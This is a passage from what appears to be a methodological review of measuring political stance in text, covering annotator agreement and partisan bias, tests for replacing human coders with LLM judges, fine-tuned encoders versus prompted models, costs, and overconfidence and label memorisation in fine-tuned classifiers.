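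These checks indicate that the authors were not unusually poor or self-serving coders, at least on yes-or-no questions. No trained and calibrated team took part, so the checks don't show how well one would do, and the Pakistani result suggests that the authors set a low standard for comparison on a complicated scheme. The specialists' figures come from 40 texts in total. Hardly any of the 14 concepts is a stance. Most concern whether a text mentions something, such as taxes or gun control. The closest to a stance is the attack on an opponent, and the coders agreed best on that concept.

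### Experts, crowd workers and partisans

Human labels differ depending on who gives them. On the 20 texts per study that the crowd workers saw, the average alpha between a crowd worker and one of the three coders was 0.20, against 0.33 for a model and a coder, and the models were closer to the coders than the crowd workers were in 11 of the 14 studies. Even on the easy texts that the specialists labelled, crowd workers matched the specialists only 68% of the time, while models matched them 90% of the time. A good judge can therefore score badly against crowd labels, which fits Narayanan's finding that one judge's scores tracked experts' scores far better than crowd workers' scores. When the researchers compared crowd workers on the same task, those who knew more about politics, followed the news more or had more education did no better.

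The questionnaire did not ask about party, so it cannot show whether coders' politics change their labels. Other studies have found effects of different sizes. Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Hope vs. Hate*, collected YouTube comments on cable news videos about LGBTQ+ issues and had a Republican, a Democrat and an independent label each of 3,750 texts as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.43. All three gave different labels on 11.3% of the texts, so those texts had no majority label. The researchers found a strong association between the raters' politics and their labels, and the labels from the untuned language models they tested were closer to those of the liberal raters.

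The gap was much smaller on global warming. According to *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as others to label a typical opinion "agree". *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) cites experiments by van der Velden in which annotators' ideology and political knowledge interfered with their judgement of political stances. The size of the gap most likely varies with the task, because deciding whether a comment is hostile to a group draws on the reader's own views of that group more than deciding whether a sentence accepts a scientific finding. But the studies used different measures, so this is a guess.

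Annotators' beliefs about the speaker can also affect their labels. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and attached party names at random. Coders were more likely to call a statement pro-immigration when it carried the name of the Greens. The name of the populist radical right also changed their choices, but the names of the mainstream parties had no effect. Because the names were random, any such effect is an error in reading the text, and removing party names before labelling prevents it. The annotators' own politics are harder to remove. Three coders who share an outlook may agree nearly all the time and be wrong together, so a high alpha does not rule out shared bias. Recruiting annotators from several parties lowers the alpha but shows more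 accurately how contested the texts are.

### What "as good as a human" can mean

A claim that a model judges political stance as well as a human may mean that the model agrees with one coder as often as another coder does, that it matches the majority label of several coders, or that it matches experts' labels. The same model can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Suppose three coders and the judge each label 90% of texts correctly on a two-label task, with independent errors. The judge will match any one coder on 82% of texts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). It will match the coders' majority label on 88%, because the majority is right 97% of the time. Each coder will match the majority on 91%, because the majority includes that coder's own vote. A researcher who compares 88% with 91% will wrongly conclude that the judge is slightly worse than a person. Even a perfect judge would match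 a single coder on only 90% of texts, so agreement with one person can never show that a machine is better than that person.

Majority labels also raised agreement in the real data. When Nakamura and colleagues scored the models against the majority label of the three coders instead of each coder's labels, alpha rose by 0.08 on average. Taking the majority label of the models raised their alpha with individual coders by 0.07. Nakamura and colleagues add that a majority vote may simply override a defensible minority reading.

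### Tests for replacing an annotator

The fair way to compare a model with human coders is to leave one coder out and measure whether that coder or the model is closer to the remaining coders. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test that needs at least three coders and about 50 to 100 texts.

The test leaves out each annotator in turn. For each text, it computes the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the left-out annotator. If the others say "for", "for" and "against", a model that says "for" scores 2/3 and a left-out annotator who says "against" scores 1/3, so the model does better on that text. The test then calculates how often the model did at least as well as the annotator across all texts, and how often the annotator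 did at least as well as the model. The model beats the annotator if a t-test shows that its rate is higher than the annotator's rate minus a margin. After correcting for the number of tests, the procedure passes the model if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Because people cost more than a model, Calderon and colleagues let the model replace them even if it does worse, up to a set margin. The margin is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, so it is larger for more expensive people. That makes sense for a budget, but an auditor who hired experts because the labels must be right may want a smaller margin.

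At least one of the six models tested, which included GPT-4o, passed on nine of the ten datasets with some form of prompting. Accuracy was a poor predictor of passing. Gemini 1.5 Flash matched the majority label on 69% of questions about the framing of climate articles and beat all four annotators, while GPT-4o matched it on 68% of comparisons between chatbot conversations and beat none of the three. People disagreed less about the climate articles, and that dataset had far more texts, which makes it easier to show that a gap is smaller than the allowed margin.

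The test needs the same people to label the same texts, but crowd workers usually label only some of them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human labels for each text, replaces one at random with the model's label, and compares the alpha of the mixed panel with that of the human panel. It repeats this on resampled texts. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, the loss in alpha is less than a tenth of the human disagreement, 1 − alpha. If the human alpha is 0.60, for example, the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.56.

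The study tested 18 models, 11 of them open models with at most 14 billion weights, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with step-by-step prompting, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. The dataset mattered more than the model or the prompt. With step-by-step prompting, every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness. On a text dataset about loneliness, alpha was 0.90 among the human annotators and 0.61 for the mixed panel with the best model, so models and people don't always have trouble with the same texts. Where people agree almost perfectly and the model does not, the older argument that the model is wrong still holds.

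The test also becomes unreliable when human agreement is very low. Because the margin grows with human disagreement, a model that answers at random starts to pass once human alpha is below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. That rules out the emotive rhetoric task, where the three doctoral students had an alpha of −0.02. When alpha is high enough, passing does seem to track accuracy. The one dataset with independently known answers was a set of images. On it, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

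Neither test can detect an error that the model shares with the annotators. If liberal coders and a model with similar leanings both wrongly label a conservative argument as hostile, the model passes. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group of annotators. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all the annotators were pooled. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. A political audit could do the same with Republicans, Democrats and independents, but it would need at least three labels per text from each group, nine in all. Pofcher and colleagues used more balanced panels than most, but had only one label per text from each group.

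## Which is more accurate: fine-tuned encoders or prompted models

Many studies have compared the two methods, and they disagree about which is more accurate. Bucher and Martini found that fine-tuned encoders beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on all four of their tasks, once by 33 points of accuracy. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, found that GPT-4 beat a fine-tuned BERT in all 11 countries he studied, and by 13 points in the United States. Neither gap is a good guide to how the methods compare on stance, because most of the disagreement comes from differences in prompt wording, the origin of the labels and the number of training examples. An encoder trained on about 1,000 examples of a task usually equals or beats a prompted model, but with about 200 examples either can be more accurate.

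Most of the prompted models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the reasons for the gaps in accuracy still apply.

### Four tasks and four prompts

Bucher and Martini used four collections of political text that people had already labelled. They set aside 200 texts from each for testing and fine-tuned five small models on the rest: DeBERTa, ELECTRA, XLNet and two sizes of RoBERTa. They trained each of these models three times from different random starting points and averaged the scores. The prompted models received no examples and labelled each collection in full. The table compares the models' accuracy with that of a program that always outputs the most common label.

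| Task | Labels | Most common label only | Best fine-tuned model | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of *New York Times* articles on the economy | 2 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Stance of tweets on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination | 2 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Anger in German political texts | 2 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Nationalist parties' opposition to the EU | 3 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

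On economic news, the prompted models were five or six points behind. On the tweets they did little better than the program that always gives the same answer, and on the last two tasks they did far worse than it. Bucher and Martini's explanation is that these tasks are specialised and that the pretraining data rarely included anything like them. But the prompts in their appendix suggest a simpler explanation for each of the three failures.

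The tweet prompt described earlier never named Kavanaugh. Liu and Shi (2024), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Text Classification in Political Science*, gave GPT-3.5 tweets from the same collection with a prompt that did name him, asking whether the tweet's author approved or opposed his confirmation, without further rules. GPT-3.5 reached an F1 of only 0.51. When it labelled a tweet as approving, it was right 94% of the time, but it found only 35% of the approving tweets. Kavanaugh's supporters often attacked his accusers or the Democrats, and GPT-3.5 misclassified these attacks as opposition to Kavanaugh.

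Liu and Shi then built a better prompt from human labels. A program grouped the tweets by similarity into 80 clusters and picked the most central tweet of each. A language model explained the human label of each of these 80 tweets and condensed the explanations into rules, which the researchers checked. Under the rules in the new prompt, tone matters only where it directly affects the stance, and mocking the accusers, discrediting their allegations and complaining about delays all count as approval.

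With these rules and still no example tweets in the prompt, GPT-3.5's F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.93, and Mistral Medium's rose from 0.59 to 0.92. The researchers who first published the tweets had trained a BERT classifier on them that scored 0.94.

Liu and Shi's figures are probably a little too high, because they scored the new prompt on the whole collection, including the 80 tweets used to write the rules. The collection also contains many retweets. Liu and Shi used 3,660 tweets, while Bucher and Martini had 1,173 after merging those with identical text. Some of the tweets that Liu and Shi scored therefore probably repeated one of the 80. Duplicates may have raised BERT's score in the same way. Even so, a dozen lines of rules raised GPT-3.5's F1 by about 40 points, to within about one point of BERT. Writing those rules required 80 human labels, although people describe prompting as a method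 that needs no labelled data.

The anger scores are stranger. Random guessing would get about half the labels right on a two-label task, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus got 15% right and GPT-4 got 20%. A model that cannot detect anger would not be wrong that consistently. The published F1 scores imply that GPT-4 labeled more than nine in ten of the calm texts angry and about four in ten of the angry texts calm. That makes sense only if the labels were swapped somewhere between the model's reply and the score.

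The prompts in the appendix show how the answers could have been reversed. Bucher and Martini code every label as a number, and three of the four prompts list the labels in numerical order, starting with 0. The anger prompt instead lists "Angry", coded as 1, before "Non-Angry", coded as 0. A program that converted the first listed label to 0 and the second to 1 would have reversed every answer to that prompt. This is a reconstruction, and Bucher and Martini do not mention the possibility. If it is right, the true accuracies are 0.85 for GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus and 0.80 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 to 0.89 for the fine-tuned models.

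On the EU task, the prompt and the human coders used different definitions. The coders put a party in the middle category if it criticised EU policies or demanded reforms, and in the top category if it attacked EU institutions or wanted to leave. The prompt was about demands to leave and offered the labels neutral, pro-leave and very pro-leave. A party that wants to reform farm subsidies and stay in the EU belongs in the coders' middle category, but the correct label under the prompt is "neutral". The middle category holds 83% of the texts, so this difference alone could account for most of the errors. The fine-tuned models did not use the prompt and learned the coders' boundaries from about 3,100 examples.

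The economic news comparison does not have this fault, and the fine-tuned models scored five points higher in it. Their scores on the other tasks are also sound. DeBERTa scored 0.94 on tweets it had not seen, which shows that a small model can judge one fixed target well. The choice of model mattered a good deal, though, since XLNet scored 0.83 and ELECTRA 0.74 on the same tweets.

Better rules do not make models accurate on every task. Liu and Shi also used prompted models to sort 3,000 campaign advertisements from the 2018 American elections into those that promote a candidate, attack one or contrast two. Even with optimised prompts and a further model to settle disagreements, F1 was 0.93 for promotion but only about 0.55 for attacks and 0.50 for contrasts. Some very similar advertisements had different human labels, so inconsistent labelling probably explains part of the low scores. Liu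 and Shi did not train an encoder on the advertisements.

### What the label records

Törnberg gave GPT-4 single tweets that members of parliament had written in the two months before an election, and asked it to guess which of the two largest parties the author belonged to. He used 500 tweets for most countries and 200 for Sweden, New Zealand and Poland, half from each party. He trained the BERT classifiers on 5,000 other tweets per party. For the American tweets he also recruited three researchers with doctorates in political science or a related field, and ten crowd workers per tweet.

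| Who guessed the American author's party | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.934 |
| Three experts, majority vote | 0.860 |
| Ten crowd workers, most common answer | 0.854 |
| One expert, on average | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.808 |
| One crowd worker, on average | 0.804 |
| Naive Bayes, a classifier that only counts words | 0.792 |

This task does not measure stance. Its labels record the author's party, which is only a proxy, and many of the tweets take no position on anything. One tweet marks Down Syndrome Awareness Month and praises the contributions of people with Down syndrome to their communities. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that a Democrat had written it. GPT-4 correctly guessed a Republican, explaining that Republicans sometimes connect the subject with their opposition to abortion. But the tweet does not mention abortion, so a stance codebook with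 abortion as the target would require the label "neither". Knowing such associations helps a judge understand allusions, but it could also lead the judge to assign a stance to a text that takes none.

BERT was also a weak baseline. Törnberg used the smaller version of the 2018 model, and the only version he names was pretrained on English text, although the tweets came from countries such as Sweden, Poland and Turkey. In the United States, where the tweets were in English, BERT beat the word-counting classifier by less than two points, so it had learned little beyond which words go with which party. Its training tweets came from the whole period of the database and the test tweets from the last weeks of a campaign, when new topics appear. GPT-4 had the highest accuracy everywhere, but in some countries its lead was within the margin of error.

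Törnberg had a good reason to use party as the label. When human coders supply both the training and test labels, the encoder learns the coders' habits, including their mistakes, and is marked correct for repeating them. A prompted model has no access to those habits. Suppose one in ten tweets about a court nominee criticises only the press coverage, and the coders always label such tweets "neither" although the codebook doesn't mention them. An encoder learns to do the same from the examples. A prompted model that labels half of these tweets "for" loses five points of accuracy without misreading any of them.

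If the coders' habit is a sensible convention for the researcher's purpose, the encoder's higher score reflects better accuracy, and the researcher should add the convention to the prompt. If the habit is a mistake, the encoder scores higher because it repeats the mistake, not because it is more accurate. A comparison on a single team's labels cannot show which is true, and every comparison below has this weakness to some degree.

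### The number of labels and the number of examples

In *Selecting Between BERT and GPT for Text Classification in Political Science Research*, Wang, Qu and Ye (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has 340 million weights, on 200, 500 and 1,000 examples from each of five collections. They prompted GPT-4o with no examples, one per label or two per label. The table shows accuracy, using the best GPT-4o result where they tried several settings.

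| Task | Labels | RoBERTa, 200 examples | RoBERTa, 500 | RoBERTa, 1,000 | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, one or two per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic news, positive or negative | 2 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Topics in party manifestos | 8 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Topics in New Zealand parliamentary speeches | 8 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Types of COVID-19 policy | 20 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
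| Topics in State of the Union speeches | 22 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

With 1,000 training examples, RoBERTa was ahead on three tasks and level on two. With 200, it was ahead on the two eight-label tasks, about level on economic news, and behind on the COVID-19 policies and the State of the Union speeches. The test sets had 300 to 382 texts, so each score has a margin of error of about ±0.05, and the small differences may be due to chance.

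In Wang and colleagues' results, GPT-4o did worst relative to RoBERTa with eight labels and held up well with 20 and 22, which fits poorly with their conclusion that prompting works best when there are few labels and the task is easy. A better explanation is that prompting works better the more of the coding rule a label's name conveys. "Curfew" and "Quarantine" need little explanation. "Fabric of Society" and "Political System", which appear in both eight-label schemes, are so broad that an outsider can only guess where the coding team drew their boundaries. Stance labels fall between the two. "For" and "against" are clear to anyone who knows the target, but coders have to agree on what counts as "neither".

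The example counts also leave out the 300 labelled texts in Wang and colleagues' validation set. A researcher with only 200 labelled texts in total could not have a validation set that size, and would probably get a worse classifier than one would expect from the table.

The economic news task also shows why scores from different studies cannot be compared directly. Wang and colleagues and Bucher and Martini both took their articles from data that Barberá and colleagues published in 2021. RoBERTa-large reached an accuracy of 0.92 in Bucher and Martini's study and 0.74 in Wang and colleagues'. The prompted models differed by a similar amount, with GPT-4 at 0.87 in the first study and the newer GPT-4o at 0.70 in the second. A likely cause is that Bucher and Martini dropped every paragraph that the coders had marked as mixed, neutral or uncertain, which left the clear cases. Both methods scored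 about 17 points higher in their study, but the gap between the methods was four or five points in each. It is therefore more informative to compare methods tested on the same texts.

### Named targets and other languages

Two comparisons from 2026 concern stance towards named targets, and neither uses only English. Puschmann and Meyer (2026), in *Gaging LLMs' strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis*, had five people label 264 paragraphs from German news articles as supportive, opposed or neutral. The targets were climate protest movements, a national speed limit and compulsory heat pumps. The researchers used the majority label as the standard.

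Puschmann and Meyer's prompt was much more detailed than Bucher and Martini's. It included descriptions of the targets, definitions of each label, and rules that merely reporting a decision is not support and that a quoted person's view counts if the article echoes it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached a macro-F1 of 0.76, GPT-4o 0.74, and Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, 0.72. An entailment classifier with no training on the task reached 0.50. A small encoder trained with SetFit, a method designed for very few examples, reached 0.62.

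This is the clearest win for prompting on a real stance task, but the evidence is limited. The SetFit encoder has about 33 million weights by the researchers' count, a tenth of RoBERTa-large. If they kept a fifth of the paragraphs for testing it, as they did on another task, it was trained on about 210 paragraphs and tested on about 53. With so few test paragraphs, the margin of error is ±0.13, so its true score could be 0.75. The five human coders also agreed only moderately, with an alpha between 0.54 and 0.62 depending on the target, which limits how well any method can score. On easier tasks, the small encoder did about as well as GPT-4o. Its accuracy was 0.91 against GPT-4o's 0.89 on whether an article was political, and both had 0.88 on whether an article dealt with a given issue.

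The other comparison is *Understanding LLM Performance Gaps* (Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Vaškevičius and colleagues, 2026), from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. The researchers collected about 1,000 texts each in English, Lithuanian and Russian from Lithuanian news sites and social media, and annotators labelled the stance of each text towards Ukraine, Russia, NATO, the USA and China. The researchers fine-tuned four open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and did not test encoders. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

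The best of the four models, Google's Gemma 2 9B, reached a weighted F1 (an average in which common labels count for more) of 0.76 in English, 0.72 in Lithuanian and 0.70 in Russian. Fine-tuning beat prompting throughout, even when the prompts included the five most similar labelled texts. The tuned open models also beat a prompted GPT-4.1, but the report doesn't include GPT-4.1's scores, so the size of the gap is unknown.

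Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues stress that accuracy is lower in Russian and warn that hostile actors could exploit this. Their evidence for the difference is weak. They trained each model three times, and the resulting interval is ±0.007 for English but ±0.138 for Russian, so the Russian score could be well above the English one.

No study here shows that one method loses more accuracy than the other outside English. Törnberg's result for foreign languages mostly reflects the use of an English BERT. Bucher and Martini found that ELECTRA did about as well on the German anger texts as on an English translation of them, so machine translation is a workable option for languages that have no encoder.

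### Left, centre or right

Some researchers need to measure a text's political slant rather than its stance on one target. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning with prompting on ten datasets in five languages. Two of the datasets label English news articles as left, centre or right, and two label articles or headlines as hyperpartisan (strongly one-sided) or not.

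The prompted models did little better than guessing at distinguishing left, centre and right. Llama 3.1 8B, the best of them, had an average F1 of 0.42 with instructions alone. When it reasoned step by step, it reached 0.42 on one dataset and 0.47 on the other. Adding a codebook written with a political scientist generally lowered the scores. Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large reached 0.67 and 0.66 on the two datasets, and Maggini and colleagues' fine-tuned version of the same Llama model reached 0.78 and 0.80.

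Llama improved by more than 30 points without becoming any larger, so the improvement came from the examples. The labels in one of the datasets come from AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of news sources. If the label describes the source more than the article, a model trained on 17,000 articles can learn each source's style and usual topics, which it could not get from a written definition of "left". The fine-tuned models may therefore be better at recognising outlets than at judging slant.

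The gap was much smaller on hyperpartisan text. On full articles, RoBERTa-large scored 0.87 after training on only 645 of them, and Llama with a codebook scored 0.81. On headlines, RoBERTa-large scored 0.85, and Llama scored 0.81 when prompted with nine randomly chosen examples per label. These are Llama's best test scores among many prompt versions, so they overstate its performance. With other numbers of examples, its score on full articles ranged from 0.59 to 0.75.

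Maggini and colleagues prompted only open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which were small even in 2024. Their finding that fine-tuning beats prompting is therefore weak evidence about the large commercial models that most auditors would use. They also report weighted F1, which, like accuracy, can be high for a classifier that always picks the most common label when labels are unbalanced. On one set of Bulgarian tweets, labeling every tweet harmless would have scored about 0.95.

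### The comparisons side by side

| Comparison | Labels | Language | Target named in the prompt | Human-labelled examples for training | Newest prompted models | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucher and Martini, Kavanaugh tweets | 2 | English | No | About 1,000 | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | Encoder, by 0.33 |
| Liu and Shi, Kavanaugh tweets | 2 | English | Yes | 80, to write the prompt | GPT-3.5, Mistral Medium | About equal |
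| Wang and colleagues, five tasks | 2 to 22 | English | No target | 200 to 1,000 | GPT-4o | With 1,000 examples: encoder on three, equal on two |
| Maggini and colleagues, left, centre or right | 3 | English | No target | 17,000 and 45,000 | Llama 3.1 8B and similar | Encoder, by 0.2 or more; fine-tuned language models better still |
| Puschmann and Meyer, climate stance | 3 | German | Yes | About 210 | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Prompted model, by 0.10 to 0.14 |
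| Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues, five targets | 3 | English, Lithuanian, Russian | Yes | Under 1,000 per language | GPT-4.1 | Fine-tuned language model; no encoder tested |

The table leaves out Törnberg because his labels are parties. Only two of the remaining comparisons set an encoder against a prompted model that was given the target and the labelling rules. One used short American tweets and found the two about equally accurate. The other used German news paragraphs and a very small encoder, and the prompted models were more accurate. No study in the table tested a well-resourced encoder against a recent commercial model on a stance task with a full codebook, which is the comparison an auditor most needs.

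The largest gap is the lack of comparisons between fine-tuned encoders and newer prompted models. The newest prompted models in the table, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1, came out in the first half of 2025. Hilbig tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 34 political science tasks but included no fine-tuned encoder. Nakamura and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with human coders, also without an encoder.

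Prompted models have probably improved relative to fine-tuned encoders since these comparisons. The prompted models in Bucher and Martini's study lacked clear rules, and newer models make better use of such rules, as Nakamura and colleagues found with their rewritten Cold War codebook.

Encoders have changed less than prompted models. Maggini and colleagues tested ModernBERT, a redesigned encoder from late 2024. Its larger version scored 0.84 on hyperpartisan text, against 0.86 for RoBERTa-large from 2019. The two were about equal at classifying text as left, centre or right. An encoder could still be more accurate than the newest prompted models where the labels follow unwritten conventions.

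### Cost and speed

Encoders cost almost nothing to run, and most of the expense is human labelling. Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on an A100 graphics processor rented for $1.20 an hour. Training took three and a half minutes with 200 examples and eight and a half minutes, or about 17 cents, with 1,000. The model then took about 10 milliseconds to classify each new text. Training takes longer on an ordinary computer, where Törnberg needed about three hours to fine-tune BERT on 10,000 tweets.

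GPT-4o had no training cost, but at $5 per million tokens its total bill exceeded the encoder's after 150 to 200 texts. With two examples of each of 20 labels in the prompt, its bill exceeded the encoder's after a few texts. These 2024 prices cover only computing, which is the smaller part of the encoder's cost. At Burnham's rate of about 300 tweets in three hours, labelling 1,000 training examples takes a person about ten hours. Both methods also need a human-labelled test set.

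Computing costs matter more with large collections. Puschmann and Meyer estimate that GPT-4o would cost $2,300 to $2,500 to label their full collection of 1.1 million German articles. At 10 milliseconds per text, RoBERTa-large would take about three hours and cost less than $4 in processor time. Even if long articles took five times as long, the cost would be under $20. GPT-4o also used more energy. Puschmann and Meyer estimate that it used about 306 watt-hours for 5,486 requests, while their small encoder used about 0.01 watt-hours for 3,598 texts.

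An encoder is also easier to preserve, because a researcher can save its weights and rerun it years later, while a company can change or withdraw a commercial model. Day-to-day variation is a smaller concern. When Puschmann and Meyer ran one task three times, GPT-4o gave the same label in all three runs for 98% of the articles, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so for 99%.

For a chatbot audit, the number of targets usually determines which method makes sense. The example audit described earlier has 50 political questions and 10,000 answers. At Puschmann and Meyer's rate, GPT-4o would label all the answers for a little over $20. Training a separate encoder for each question on 200 examples would require 10,000 human labels, as many as there are answers. Fine-tuning makes sense for an audit only if one classifier can handle many targets or the auditor repeatedly uses the same few questions.

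## What long training does to a small classifier

Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three epochs, and for years many researchers did the same. Recent work on political text allows more epochs and keeps the best version found along the way. *Beyond Ideological Similarity* (2026) allows up to 10 epochs, *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) up to 20, and *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (Melnyk, Dolny and colleagues, 2026) up to 25. Long training rarely makes the predicted labels much worse, but it makes the classifier far too confident and can lead it to reproduce mistakes in its training labels. With only about 1,000 training texts, stopping too soon is often the bigger risk.

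### Learning curves

With 1,000 training texts and batches of 16, one epoch is 63 weight updates, so three epochs make 189 and 20 epochs make 1,260. Learning curves show the loss on the training texts, and the loss and accuracy on the validation texts, after each epoch. The table gives invented but typical values for a task with two labels.

| Epoch | Updates so far | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation accuracy |
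|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 252 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 630 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 1,260 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Training loss falls towards zero because the classifier has more than enough weights to fit 1,000 texts. Validation accuracy rises quickly and then levels off. Validation loss falls for a few epochs and then climbs. Here it nearly doubles while accuracy stays the same.

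Dölek and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *StutterStigma-TR*, found this pattern on a task close to stance detection. They fine-tuned a Turkish BERT on 4,333 social media posts about stuttering that people had labelled as stigmatising, supportive or neither. On average over three runs, validation loss was lowest at epoch 4 of 20. Validation macro-F1 was highest at epoch 15, but it had changed little since the early epochs. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports similar curves for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to choose which AI model should handle a request. Over 20 runs, validation loss was lowest at epochs 4 to 5, and F1 rose slowly before levelling off between epochs 7 and 12.

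A large gap between training and validation scores does not show that a classifier is bad. Dölek and Sadeghzadeh's final model had a macro-F1 of 99% on its training posts and 76% on the validation posts. A plain Turkish BERT had a smaller gap (94% and 75%) but was no better on new posts.

### Why loss rises while accuracy stays flat

Accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability, while cross-entropy loss depends on the probability given to the correct label. Suppose the classifier in the table labels 80 of 100 validation texts correctly, and at epoch 4 it always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.80. The loss is −ln(0.80), or 0.22, on each correct text and −ln(0.20), or 1.61, on each wrong one, so the average is 0.50. By epoch 20 it chooses the same labels but gives each a probability of 0.99. The loss is now 0.01 on each correct text and 4.61 on each wrong one,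 so the average rises to 0.93 while accuracy stays at 80%.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by becoming more confident, so its confidence keeps growing. In one of their image classifiers, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), the confidence of fine-tuned models that generate text, such as Llama 3.1, also rose from epoch to epoch, while the quality of their answers often fell.

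Higher confidence without better accuracy does no harm if a researcher uses only the labels, but it makes confidence thresholds useless. With a cut-off of 0.9, the researcher would discard all 100 texts at epoch 4 and none at epoch 20, although 20 of the labels are wrong at both epochs.

The usual repair, temperature scaling, is the division by a temperature T mentioned earlier:

p(label) = exp(z_label / T) / Σ exp(z / T)

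The researcher leaves the weights alone and picks the T that gives the lowest loss on the validation set. In the example, the two labels' scores differ by 4.60 at a probability of 0.99 and by 1.39 at a probability of 0.80. Setting T to 4.60/1.39, about 3.3, therefore brings the probabilities back to 0.80 and the loss back to 0.50.

Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of Guo and colleagues' text classifiers from 8.0% to 4.1% on news topics and from 6.6% to 1.8% on the sentiment of film reviews. It did not help on a collection of Reuters stories, where the error was already below 1%. These networks were older and smaller than BERT, but the method works the same way on any classifier that uses softmax. Its main limit is that the same temperature, T, applies to all texts. If a classifier is overconfident about immigration and well calibrated on taxes, T will be a compromise that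 suits neither. A T chosen on tweets from one election campaign may also not suit the next.

### Memorising wrong labels

Long training can also make the classifier's labels worse when some of the training labels are wrong. This matters for political text, where even careful coders often disagree.

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, studied how BERT learns from wrong labels. They trained it on named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text, and randomly changed up to half of the training labels. Training and validation scores both rose quickly, then levelled off for several epochs. During this plateau, BERT predicted the correct labels for the mislabelled training examples. It then memorised the wrong labels, and its validation score fell. With 30% of the labels wrong,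 the validation score on the plateau was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. With no wrong labels, the score did not fall however long training lasted. A BERT that started from random weights had no such plateau, so this resistance to wrong labels comes from pretraining.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) reports the same order in language models trained on addition problems, some with wrong answers. The models first gave the right sums even for the mislabelled problems and only later memorised the wrong answers.

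Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) found in *NoiseBench* that human mistakes do not work the same way. If they did, a researcher could avoid most of the damage by stopping on the plateau. The researchers compared carefully corrected labels for news texts with six other sets of labels for the same texts, which came from experts, crowd workers, automatic methods and GPT-3.5 and all contained real errors. They also made artificial errors at similar rates.

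With artificial errors, the classifier memorised the wrong labels late in training, as Tänzer and colleagues had found. With real errors, it fitted them from the beginning. The experts' labels had an error rate of only 5.5%, but training on them lowered F1 from 94.0 to 89.8. Artificial errors at almost the same rate lowered it to 93.7. Merdjanovska and colleagues also tried ideal early stopping, choosing the epoch that scored best against the correct test labels, which nobody can do in practice. This raised F1 from 77.2 to only 77.8, averaged over the clean labels and the six sets with errors. Training only on the sentences with correct labels raised it to 86.0.

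The two results are compatible if the effect of label errors depends on their type. Random errors have no pattern, so a classifier can fit them only by memorising each example, which takes time. Real errors often follow a pattern, such as the coders' habits discussed earlier, which the classifier can learn in the first epoch. Validation against labels from the same coders will not detect these errors. Early stopping therefore protects against slips of attention but not against consistent misreadings.

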